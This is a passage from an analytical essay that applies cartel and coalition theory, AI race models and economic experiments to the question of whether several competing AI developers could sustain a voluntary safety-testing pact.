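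The outsider can also be a large firm. Zhao (2016), in *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity*, let firms choose their capacity and found a case in which only moderately productive firms gain by joining the cartel, while the most productive prefer to compete. That would be the worst arrangement for a safety pact, because the developer with the most advanced models would be free to go ahead. It is also commercially plausible, because the leader has the most to gain by winning customers from developers that are holding back. Unequal developers could probably settle who stays out more easily than identical ones, but the outsider might be the developer whose participation matters most.

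### Binding quotas and enforceable contracts

Selten's firms can refuse to bargain, but they can't break quotas they have agreed to. This assumption makes cooperation easier, because a firm in a cartel would gain by breaking its quota. In a full cartel of four, each firm produces 1/8 and earns 0.0625. If one firm could exceed its quota while the others kept to theirs, it would produce 5/16 and earn about 0.098, or 56% more.

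Selten assumed that firms can bargain openly and enforce their agreements perfectly. Barrett's caveat about cooperation among firms implies that developers could do both under a lawful pact but would struggle to do either under an unlawful one. Selten's table is therefore closer to a best case for a legally permitted pact than to a forecast for a tacit understanding. Even in this best case, full membership fails with five firms, because a contract binds only those who sign it.

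Bos and Harrington's model has no binding quotas. Cartel members keep to the agreed price because undercutting it would set off a permanent price war in which nobody makes a profit. This works if firms care enough about future profits, but Barrett's objection to the Grim strategy applies here too, since everyone would rather forgive a lapse than carry out the punishment. The threat also requires the other firms to be able to serve the whole market at a price equal to cost if any one firm dropped out. If computing power is scarce, AI developers may not have that much spare capacity.

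Barrett also distinguished a setting in which people organise their own cooperation but a government could step in. AI developers are partly in this position. A government could enforce a pact among them or penalise companies that stayed out, which no one can do to a sovereign country in the same way.

### What rivalry adds to the public-good problem

Unlike a price cartel, which benefits its members at their customers' expense, a safety pact costs its members money and protects people who may include their customers. In both cases, an outsider gains sales that the members give up, but an outsider to a safety pact also benefits from the members' precautions.

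An example with invented numbers shows how these two advantages interact. Five companies compete in Selten's market without any agreement on output. They consider a testing programme that would add 0.05 to the cost of each unit sold, equal to 30% of the profit margin they earn when none of them test. The table sets each company's profit in that no-testing case at 100 and leaves out the value of safety.

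| Companies that test | Profit of each tester | Profit of each non-tester |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 56 | 110 |
| 2 | 64 | 121 |
| 3 | 72 | 132 |
| 4 | 81 | 144 |
| 5 | 90 | – |

A company loses 44% of its profit if it tests alone, but only about 10% if all five companies test, because the price then rises and customers pay five sixths of the added cost. If one company leaves a pact among all five while the other four keep testing, its profit rises from 90 to 144, where 100 is its profit when no company tests. Without rivalry, it would have saved only the cost of its own tests.

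But rivalry also makes the other four less willing to continue if one company leaves. Suppose each company's testing brings a safety benefit worth 4 points to every company. If all five test, each ends up with 110 points, compared with 100 if none do. If one leaves and the other four keep testing, each of the four has only 97, so they stop. The company that left then has 100 instead of 110. Knowing this, it stays, and the full pact is stable.

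The full pact holds as long as each company's testing is worth between about 2 and 4.75 points to every company. At the top of that range, the safety from a full pact is worth 2.4 times what the members give up. In the linear game with five companies, the corresponding limit was 1.25 times. If the benefit rises to 6 points, the other four members continue the pact after the fifth leaves, because they still have 105 each. The fifth then has 168, compared with 120 as a member, so the pact settles at four.

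Competition can thus help a pact of moderate value by making it not worth continuing unless every company takes part. The threat to stop is credible by Barrett's standard, but it means that one company's refusal ends all the testing. The example also assumes that the others find out about the refusal and can stop in time. If an outsider could train a much better model in secret, it might take their customers before they found out.

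The problem also changes if customers care about safety. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) found that when customers value sustainable products, letting firms coordinate output or prices makes them invest more in sustainability. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) advise governments that want more sustainability to permit agreements on output but not on the investments themselves. If customers choose the more reliable AI product, developers already have a reason to outdo each other on reliability, and a pact that fixes a common standard could weaken it. This concern is weaker for catastrophic risks, because most of the damage would fall on people other than the customer, so competition gives developers little reason to prevent it.

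### Benefits that only members receive

*The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2010) models a setting fairly close to a safety pact, in which competing firms decide whether to join a common effort to reduce pollution by signing an agreement with a regulator. Signing lowers a firm's expected costs, for example by preventing a tax, and firms that don't sign receive a share β of these savings.

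If β is 1, outsiders benefit as much as members, so no firm signs. A firm outside the agreement sells at least as much as one inside and pays nothing towards the clean-up. The exception is an agreement that would collapse if any one member left, for instance because the remaining members could not meet the regulator's industry-wide target. The smallest group that profits from signing can then hold together, much like the full pact in the testing example.

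The result changes if members keep some of the benefits to themselves. Each additional signatory increases members' cost advantage over outsiders. Once enough firms have signed, members earn more than outsiders, and every firm in the industry signs. The number needed must be greater than δ/(1 − β), where δ is the cost that a member's effort adds to its production, relative to the saving it creates, and β is the share of the benefits that reaches outsiders. If δ is 0.8 and half the benefits reach outsiders, the formula gives 1.6, so at least two members are needed. If three quarters reach outsiders, at least four are needed. If nine tenths do, five companies are too few and none signs. The true numbers may be higher, because members also bear the direct cost of reducing pollution.

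Enough firms still have to join at the start. Brau and Carraro propose a rule that the agreement takes effect only once a minimum number of firms have signed. In the linear game, a threshold above the smallest profitable coalition was not credible. Here the rule only has to get the firms past the critical number, after which each prefers to be a member. Brau and Carraro cite a count in which all but two of 122 environmental treaties had a minimum participation rule, but they knew of no such rule in agreements among firms.

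Members of an AI safety pact can't keep protection from a catastrophe to themselves, so for that benefit β is close to 1. They could keep shared testing tools or cheaper insurance to themselves. Governments could add privileges, as Britain did when it gave signatories of its climate agreements an 80% reduction in an energy levy. But members would then gain from keeping competitors out. Brau and Carraro found that signatories have a reason to limit membership, and they recommend against letting them do so. They also found that a compulsory minimum effort can raise profits by pushing output down towards the level a cartel would choose. A regulator that offered privileges to a safety pact would therefore have to check that its members had increased their testing, rather than only reduced their output.

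### When rival pacts can form

All these models allow only one agreement at a time. Khan and Peeters (2024), in *Stable cartel configurations*, let firms form several cartels. In their model, cartels and independent firms choose output simultaneously, and firms' products may differ.

In Khan and Peeters' model, a cartel of firms selling identical products is stable only when the industry has two firms, while in Selten's it is stable with up to four. The order of moves explains this difference better than Khan and Peeters' suggestion that Selten left out the test of whether a member would gain by leaving, since his firms do compare their profits inside and outside the cartel. In a full cartel of three, each firm earns 1/12 in both models. If one leaves in Khan and Peeters' model, the other two cut their joint output but can't commit to a quota first, and the leaver earns 1/9. In Selten's model,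 the remaining two set their quotas before anyone produces. They foresee that the leaver would expand if they cut back, so they don't, and the leaver earns only 1/16. Whether three firms are few enough to sustain a full cartel therefore depends here on whether members can make binding commitments before outsiders respond.

When products differ and there are at least four firms, Khan and Peeters find that a single cartel is never stable. Only a pair could hold together on its own, and whenever two firms gain by staying in a pair, two of the outsiders gain by forming another. The stable arrangement is a set of pairs with at most one firm left over. This arrangement also requires fairly distinct products. By their formulas, with five firms, an extra unit sold by a rival must lower a firm's price by at most about 23% as much as an extra unit sold by the firm itself. If products are more alike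 than that, no cartel is stable. Developers that sell similar models to the same customers may well exceed this limit.

Members of a safety pact would welcome a second pact. In the linear game with five companies and a benefit of 0.6 from each contribution, the stable pact had two members and each outsider gained 1.2. If two outsiders could form their own pact, they would, because each would then gain 1.4. Neither pact would lose members, because a company that left would cause its partner to stop testing too. Four of the five companies would be testing, and the five companies' total gain would rise from 4 to 8.

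American and Chinese developers might find it easier to form separate pacts than to negotiate a joint one. But each pact would have to be worthwhile for its own members. If the benefit were 0.4, the first pact would need three companies, and the two left outside would be too few to form another.

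## Models of AI races: what they say about the number of developers

The firms in the previous section compete for sales. In models of AI races, the developer that first reaches some decisive capability takes most of the benefits, but it may also cause a disaster for everyone if it took few precautions.

### Skill, risk-taking and the number of teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

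A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e the teams' enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a stronger one by skimping on safety.

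If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut might also cause a disaster in a race the team would have won anyway. With many rivals, it probably wouldn't have won, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

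If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety can't exceed its lead over the second team divided by e. If it did, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. This lead tends to shrink as the number of teams grows, so the winner becomes less safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones are more careful. With more teams, each takes more risk at any given capability, but the winner is more likely to be strong, so the chance of disaster can rise or fall. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when e is 0.5.

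| Teams | No capabilities known, μ = 2 | Own capability known, μ = 2 | All capabilities known, μ = 2 | Own capability known, μ = 5 | All capabilities known, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 65% | 17% | 38% |

When μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is lowest with four or five teams and rises steeply as more join. Frontier developers release models and publish test results, so they know a lot about one another. The columns for public capabilities therefore probably fit them best, and in those columns every additional team raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. At μ = 2 with public capabilities, a merger that reduced five teams to four would lower the risk from 45% to 39%.

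Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, doubt that information is as harmful as this model implies. In the model, information does harm because teams know exactly what it takes to outdo each other and doing slightly more wins everything, but nobody yet knows what it would take to build transformative AI. Information about rivals can also help to enforce an agreement, which a single-round model leaves out.

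### Which game the race is

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. It could also be an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back as long as it can count on the others to do the same.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how one model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both payoffs by c.

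Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared cost c, and an assurance game if it is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and an assurance game when c is 40.

A game of Chicken, where each country wants to do the opposite of the other, could arise in this model only if the slower country were more likely to win, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic. In Barrett's treaty game, some players sign even though others stay out, because their own efforts still achieve something. In the RAND model, once one country accelerates, the other can't prevent the shared harm by holding back, so it accelerates too.

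*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar division based on the probability of catastrophe. Two players choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its system, in which case both get −D. If one player pauses, the other has a lower expected payoff from building than from pausing when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

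How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the crossover, because a player that builds alone can't lose it. Fear of losing gives a player a reason to build only if it expects its rival to build. The essay uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a commentator sceptical of AI safety concerns, who argued that a country that held back would lose everything to a rival that built in secret. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that "breakout" from any treaty would be too easy and that climate treaties had struggled with an easier problem.

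If one of 200 countries keeps polluting, the others' cuts still prevent almost as much climate damage. The same is largely true of the five-company game with b = 0.4, where four contributions give everyone a benefit of 1.6, compared with 2 from all five. The prize in a race removes this protection. In the RAND model, one accelerating country imposes the whole shared harm, so a pact among four careful developers could leave everyone as unsafe as five careless ones would if a fifth, careless developer stayed out.

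However, the outsider would share in the catastrophe. A polluter gains by polluting whatever other countries do, but above the crossover, a developer whose rivals have all paused has its own reason to pause too. That reason applies only to disasters large enough to ruin the developer itself, not to accidents that mostly harm other people, and it does little to restrain a developer that trusts its own safety work. A comment under the essay adds that superintelligence might let the leader of a company or country live far longer, which would make winning more valuable and raise the crossover.

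Both models have only two players. In an assurance game, adding players makes trust harder. Suppose a developer will hold back only if it sees at least a 50% chance that no rival will race. With one rival, it needs 50% confidence that the rival will hold back. With four rivals that decide independently, it needs about 84% confidence in each, and with nine, about 93%. The prize may also grow with the number of rivals. If the winner in the essay's model could take W from each of four rivals, the crossover in its example would rise from 10% to about 31%.

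### Pledges and small groups in evolutionary models

In evolutionary game theory, players copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating their best move. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to study pairs of developers racing through a series of steps towards a prize. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff, and they advance at speed 1. Unsafe ones skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed, s. Developers that finish together share the prize, and an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

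Suppose s is 1.5 and profits during the race are negligible. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, the two developers do better when both are unsafe, because they reach the prize sooner. Above 33%, they would do better if both were safe, but unsafe conduct still spreads until the risk reaches 78%. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between 33% and 67%, and above that an assurance game, in which a developer does better by matching a safe rival. Unsafe conduct still spreads between 67% and 78% because a safe developer gets none of the prize if its rival is unsafe.

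Han and colleagues report that the range in which safe conduct spreads without help disappears as the number of participants grows. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every rival is safe too, which becomes less likely with more rivals. Applying the same calculation to five developers raises the threshold from 78% to about 94%.

Han and colleagues propose a safety pledge that takes effect only if both developers make it. A penalty then slows down any developer that breaks the pledge. Refusing to pledge carries no penalty, but a developer willing to pledge drops its own precautions if its rival refuses. They find that such pledges lead to good outcomes in every short race they consider. Penalizing all unsafe conduct does worse because it also discourages risks worth taking.

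If one of five developers refused to sign the pact, the other four would have to decide whether to go ahead without that developer. In the linear game they would go ahead, so a threat to cancel the pact would not be credible. In this race they would lose the whole prize to the unsafe outsider if they went ahead, so they would cancel. A rule that everyone must sign is therefore more credible here, although it lets any one developer block the pact.

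In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, small groups do better because each member's contribution is more likely to be decisive. A population of 100 splits into groups of up to 20, and each group risks a loss unless enough members follow a burdensome norm. Suppose at least half must follow it, and each member does so with a probability of one half. One member's choice then has a 37.5% chance of deciding whether a group of five meets the threshold, compared with about 18% in a group of 20.

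In the model, a group's failure harms only that group. But one AI developer's failure could harm all the others, so dividing five developers into smaller groups would not contain the damage.

### Sharing knowledge with rivals

In Stafford and Trager's model, from a preliminary draft dated July 2022, a leading state tries to keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or a discovery and an accident together. The first state to accumulate enough knowledge reaches transformative AI, which benefits it and harms the other from then on. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either state breaks the agreement, they go back to racing.

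Whether the pact holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one example, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader feels secure enough to stop sharing. Lower stakes don't necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

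Paying the laggard can fail where sharing succeeds. A leader that paid its rival to stop would pull further ahead until it no longer needed to pay. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing while it still had a chance. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume remains credible. Stafford and Trager also find cases where the pact survives even though one side can't observe whether the other is complying.

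They leave larger numbers of players to future work. In an industry with several laggards, the closest might be unwilling to stop, and the most distant might have too little to threaten the leader with. The leader could then reach agreements with the laggards in between but not with the company most likely to overtake it. Barrett's objection to the Grim strategy also applies, since both sides might prefer to renegotiate once the race had resumed.

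The threat of a renewed race is a weaker deterrent when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a chance of AGI arriving in each. If arrival is unlikely in any one round, countries can sustain cooperation as long as a steady pace earns them more along the way than mutual acceleration. As arrival becomes more likely, these interim returns matter less relative to the prize.

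Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that sharing could make a large number of developers an advantage. In Young's model, each of N developers benefits from its own capability and a common pool of knowledge but loses security when rivals advance. Five equal developers that share their work add five times as much to the pool as one, so joining the group becomes more attractive as it grows. Under certain conditions, all the developers cooperate because they fear later punishment.

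In Young's payoffs, though, developers that share nothing still benefit from the pool, and those that share get only a small bonus. The consortium Young proposes would correct this by giving only members access to shared model weights, much like the member-only benefits in Brau and Carraro's model. Young only sketches the proof, which relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, even though audits in the model miss 20% of violations. Young also concedes that a single defector could wreck the arrangement.

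### Adding coalitions to a race

None of these race models lets developers form a coalition of any size and then tests whether a member would leave or an outsider would join. The RAND report, the 2026 essay and Stafford and Trager's draft each have two players. The models by Young and by Armstrong and colleagues allow more, but each player acts for itself. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* fixes the size of its groups in advance. Han and colleagues come closest, with pledges between pairs of players. Outside the race models, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concludes that international agreements relying on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

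One can apply the usual stability tests to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by letting some teams form a pact and choose their safety levels jointly. Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's, that enmity is 1, and that all teams can adjust their safety when one leaves the pact. With five teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 without a pact, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster and gives each an expected payoff of 0.04. If all five join the pact, they choose complete safety and each has an expected payoff of 0.2.

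If one team leaves, it cuts its safety to 0.4, and the other four respond by cutting theirs to 0.6. The leaver wins 40% of the time, but 60% of its wins end in disaster, so its payoff is only 0.16. It therefore stays, and the full pact is stable even though the gain from cooperating is very large, which is the opposite of the small-coalition paradox. In the climate models, a member that leaves still benefits from the efforts of those that remain, whereas in the race the remaining teams also want the prize, so they take more risks and become harder to beat.

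At μ = 2, skill matters more, and four teams would still take full safety precautions if a fifth left their pact. The fifth team would get 0.245 by leaving and 0.2 by staying, so a pact of all five fails. A pact of four is stable, because a second team that left would get 0.14 instead of 0.16. The pact of four lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to about 10%, even though the team outside it cuts corners on safety.

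The number of teams makes a clear difference to whether all of them can stay together.

| Teams | The race is dangerous without a pact if μ is below | A full pact is stable if μ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7 |

Two teams can sustain a full pact whenever they need one, while five can do so only if cutting corners is a very effective way to win. These results also depend on members noticing a departure in time to respond. At μ = 1, a team that secretly left a five-team pact would get 0.36 instead of 0.2, and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 23%. Even with two teams, a team that left secretly would gain slightly, getting 0.54 instead of 0.5.

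## Experiments and cartel records: how many firms can hold an agreement

The models in the last three sections mostly assume that players calculate their best move and expect everyone else to do the same. Economists have tested this by having people act as firms and paying them according to their results. Some of these experiments show how many competitors can hold back together without a binding agreement. Others let players decide whether to join a pact, which tests the predicted coalition sizes directly. Real cartels add evidence from companies with a lot of money at stake, although researchers know mainly about the ones authorities caught.

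### Markets where firms cannot talk

In a typical market experiment, each participant plays one firm and chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The same participants play many rounds together. If they don't cooperate, output should settle near the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Firms that together produce less than this are colluding. Economists call the collusion tacit if the firms never discussed it.

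Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones, using the same design for groups of two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced roughly the Nash amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash amount or more. The title plays on Selten's, whose model put the limit on collusion between four firms and six. Selten's firms could negotiate binding quotas, so it isn't surprising that participants who couldn't communicate colluded less.

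*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports similar results for a market where the price equals 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce 49.5 units in total, however many firms there are. Pairs produced about 58 units, compared with 66 in the Nash equilibrium. Groups of four produced 77, close to the Nash amount of 79, and groups of six produced 90, more than the Nash amount of 85.

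Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and these groups' average output always stayed above the Nash amount. European merger policy implies a similar limit. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, cite an analysis of the European Commission's decisions which concluded that it in effect treats tacit collusion as a danger only when two firms are left.

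The evidence on three firms is less clear. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann 2016), a doctoral thesis, found that markets with three firms were as competitive as markets with four. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr 2018) instead concluded that tacit collusion declines from two firms to three and again from three to four. It combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new experiments, which had 368 participants. The difference between three firms and four is probably modest, since earlier studies had not been able to distinguish them.

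Adding a firm also changes how much each firm gains by colluding and by cheating on the others. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated this effect from the effect of the number of firms itself. In the ordinary game, a firm's gain from colluding was 0.89 times what it could gain by cheating when there were two firms, but only 0.64 times when there were four. They then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, which kept the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. With the ratio fixed, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit.

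They report that Isaac and Walker found something similar for public goods in 1988. People contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but the difference disappeared when a contribution was worth the same to each member in both group sizes. These results fit the linear game from the section on coalition theory, where the size of the smallest profitable coalition depends on the benefit of a contribution and not on the number of companies. An additional AI developer would therefore matter mainly by changing incentives. In an ordinary market, another competitor makes an agreement harder to hold because it raises the reward for cheating faster than the reward for colluding.

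Uncertainty about the other players may also matter. Martinez-Martinez and Normann designed prisoner's dilemma experiments in which, in theory, cooperation was no harder to sustain in larger groups. Cooperating was still riskier in larger groups, because there were more players who might defect. The assurance game in the previous section involves the same risk.

### When firms can talk

The heads of AI companies can talk to each other, so experiments with communication are the better comparison. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, two, four, six or eight firms each named a price between 0 and 100 for the same product. The cheapest firm served all 300 customers and the others earned nothing. In one part of the experiment, participants could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, but their promises were not binding. Fonseca and colleagues later added a similar chat to the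 quantity game described above.

The table shows the average share of the extra profit available from full collusion that the groups obtained. A negative figure means they earned less than in the Nash equilibrium.

| Firms | Price game, no chat | Price game, chat | Quantity game, no chat | Quantity game, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 31% | 92% |
| 4 | 6% | 81% | −3% | 93% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 65% | −17% | 87% |
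| 8 | 1% | 55% | – | – |

Communication made a large difference at every group size. In the quantity game, six firms that could talk did almost as well as two. In the price game, the number of firms still mattered, but eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not.

Four firms that did not talk got almost nothing, while eight that talked got more than half of what was available. These are the most striking results, and standard theory predicts neither. A firm that undercuts the others in the price game takes the whole profit once, instead of a share of 1/n in every round. Collusion among n firms is therefore sustainable only if they value the next round at least (n − 1)/n as much as the current one, which is 75% for four firms and 87.5% for eight. From the twentieth round on, the chance of another round was 5/6, or about 83%. By that standard, collusion was possible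 among four firms and impossible among eight, whether or not they talked.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the number of firms mattered more in the price game because cheating did more damage there. A single undercutter left all the others with nothing for that round, whereas a firm that overproduced in the quantity game only reduced the others' profits. A race to a decisive AI capability is closer to the price game, but the prize for cheating is much larger. An undercut firm could respond in the next round, but a developer that lost the race might never get the chance. None of these experiments includes such a prize. The success of the larger groups is therefore better evidence that developers could keep a pact on testing, where a lapse costs rivals some sales, than that they could keep a pact to slow development when everyone expects a short lead to be decisive.

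Larger groups also found it harder to recover from a lapse. When the selling price in the price game had fallen below 99, pairs returned to the maximum of 100 in the next round 19% of the time. Groups of four did so 9% of the time, groups of six 4%, and groups of eight 1%. Barrett had expected players who can talk to forgive a lapse, but these groups could talk before every round and usually failed to restore the full price. Fonseca and Normann also cite two experiments in which the opportunity to renegotiate didn't reduce cooperation. Barrett's limit on the size of an agreement may therefore be too strict, although being unable to repair an agreement is also a problem for a group.

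Cooperation can outlast the conversation that produced it. Some groups of four could chat at first and then could not. Their price in the silent part averaged 67, though it drifted down over time, compared with 6 in groups that had not yet talked. If developers behave similarly, a pact might survive a period when its members stop meeting, for instance during a lawsuit between two of them.

The kind of information firms exchange also matters. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that exchanging hard information raised prices only slightly, while exchanging soft information raised them substantially. Economists call information hard if the receiver can verify it and soft if the receiver has to take it on trust. The result is a little surprising, because proposals for AI agreements tend to emphasise verification. It suggests that audits would not replace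 regular conversations about what each developer intends to do.

Antitrust law may discourage those conversations. In the experiment in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, participants who faced sanctions were less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly, and average prices were lower when discussions were less explicit. Developers that let their lawyers restrict what they say to each other could have similar trouble coordinating, even if a court would have allowed the pact.

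Most participants in such experiments are students playing for small sums. Those in Fonseca and Normann's experiment earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour. The use of students may matter less than it seems to. Waichman, Requate and Siang compared students with managers in 2014, in markets with two and three firms. Fonseca and colleagues report that the two groups behaved alike when they could communicate freely.

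A more serious difference is that after every round, the players saw exactly what each of the other firms had done. A developer can see which models its rivals release, but it can't easily see how thoroughly they tested them or what they are training in secret. Developers also don't act in rounds, and Horstmann found less tacit collusion when participants could change their decisions at any time than when everyone moved in fixed rounds.

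### Experiments on joining a pact

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied a decision that the market experiments left out, whether to sign an agreement. They used groups of four and a game very similar to the linear one in the section on coalition theory. Each player received 20 points per round and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each contributed point gave every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other.

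Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join a pact whose members would have to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to go ahead, and the pact took effect only if they all agreed. The pact cost 2 points, which its members shared. Players who had not volunteered could keep their points and still benefit from the project.

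The following payoffs assume that outsiders contribute nothing. Without a pact or any contributions, everyone keeps 20 points.

| Members | Each member, return of 0.4 | Each outsider, return of 0.4 | Each member, return of 0.65 | Each outsider, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

The smallest profitable coalition therefore has three members when the return is 0.4 and two when it is 0.65. As in the linear game, the theory predicts coalitions of exactly those sizes.

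Eleven groups played each version for 20 rounds, which gives 220 chances to form a pact in each.

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number of members | 3 | 2 |
| Rounds in which a pact formed | 43% | 60% |
| Share of these pacts that had all four members | 83% | 68% |
| Rounds with a pact of all four | 36% | 41% |
| Volunteers went ahead when there were three of them | 23% | 37% |
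| Volunteers went ahead when there were four of them | 69% | 91% |

When a pact formed, it usually included everyone, and the players had not been aiming for a smaller one. Kosfeld and colleagues asked volunteers how many players they expected to join, and the volunteers put the probability of all four joining at more than 60% on average. When somebody stayed out, the others usually voted the pact down, even though it would have earned them more points than if nobody contributed.

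Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair outcomes. In the model they use, players subtract something from their own payoff when others earn more. With a return of 0.4, the outsider to a three-member pact earns 20.7 points more than each member, or 6.9 points when averaged over the three other players. A member who subtracts more than about half of this average gap loses more than the pact adds, and would rather have no pact. With a return of 0.65, members gain much more from the pact, so they would refuse it only if they disliked unfairness much more strongly. As the model predicts, players accepted three-member pacts more often with the higher return.

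Fairness may not be the whole explanation, though. Players contributed something even when no pact formed, an average of 4.2 points with a return of 0.4 and 8.5 with a return of 0.65. These contributions would have left them with about 22.5 and 33.6 points on average, instead of 20. A three-member pact in the first version was therefore worth less than one extra point to its members. A two-member pact in the second version would have made its members worse off, unless the outsiders kept contributing. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so they may have voted pacts down to get the fourth player to join the next time.

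Either explanation changes the theory's prediction. The smallest profitable coalition still predicted the minimum size well, since at most 4% of pacts had fewer members, but it did not predict the maximum. Staying out was risky because these players usually carried out the threat to cancel a pact unless everyone signed, a threat Barrett had dismissed.

Their refusals reduced the groups' gains in the 0.4 version. Those groups secured 51% of the largest possible gain, but would have secured about 71% if three of the four players had formed the predicted pact in every round, even with nothing from the outsider. In the 0.65 version, groups secured 70%, compared with about 48% from the predicted pact of two. Insisting on full membership therefore increased gains only where the theory predicted that half the group would stay out.

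Groups that never had the option of a pact secured 25% of the possible gain with a return of 0.4 and 62% with a return of 0.65. The pact therefore helped considerably when people contributed little without it, but the improvement from 62% to 70% was not statistically significant. Failed attempts may have done harm. With a return of 0.65, players who could have formed a pact but didn't contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 for those who never had the option. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it is a reason to worry that each developer might do less testing than before if ambitious talks fail.

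Groups improved with practice. In the last five rounds, when all four members volunteered, they went ahead at least 90% of the time. AI developers may negotiate a serious pact only a few times, so the early rounds are probably a better guide to how they would behave.

The experiment also simplified the decision in ways that favour full membership. All four players were identical, so a fair pact obviously meant equal contributions. A market leader and a lagging developer could easily disagree about whether the same three-month delay would be fair to both. Members also couldn't cheat, because the rules committed all their points once the pact took effect. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version where members could break the rule and pay a penalty. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar. That penalty was automatic, whereas a voluntary pact among developers would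 need somebody to impose it.

Governments sometimes talk like the players in this experiment. Kosfeld and colleagues cite Australia's environment minister, who said in 2001 that he did not think the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would succeed without the United States. But the protocol took effect in 2005 without American participation, so a large outsider doesn't always stop the others from going ahead. Company executives might be less willing to do so, because the outsider would be a direct competitor and they would have to justify the lost sales to investors.

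### How long real cartels last

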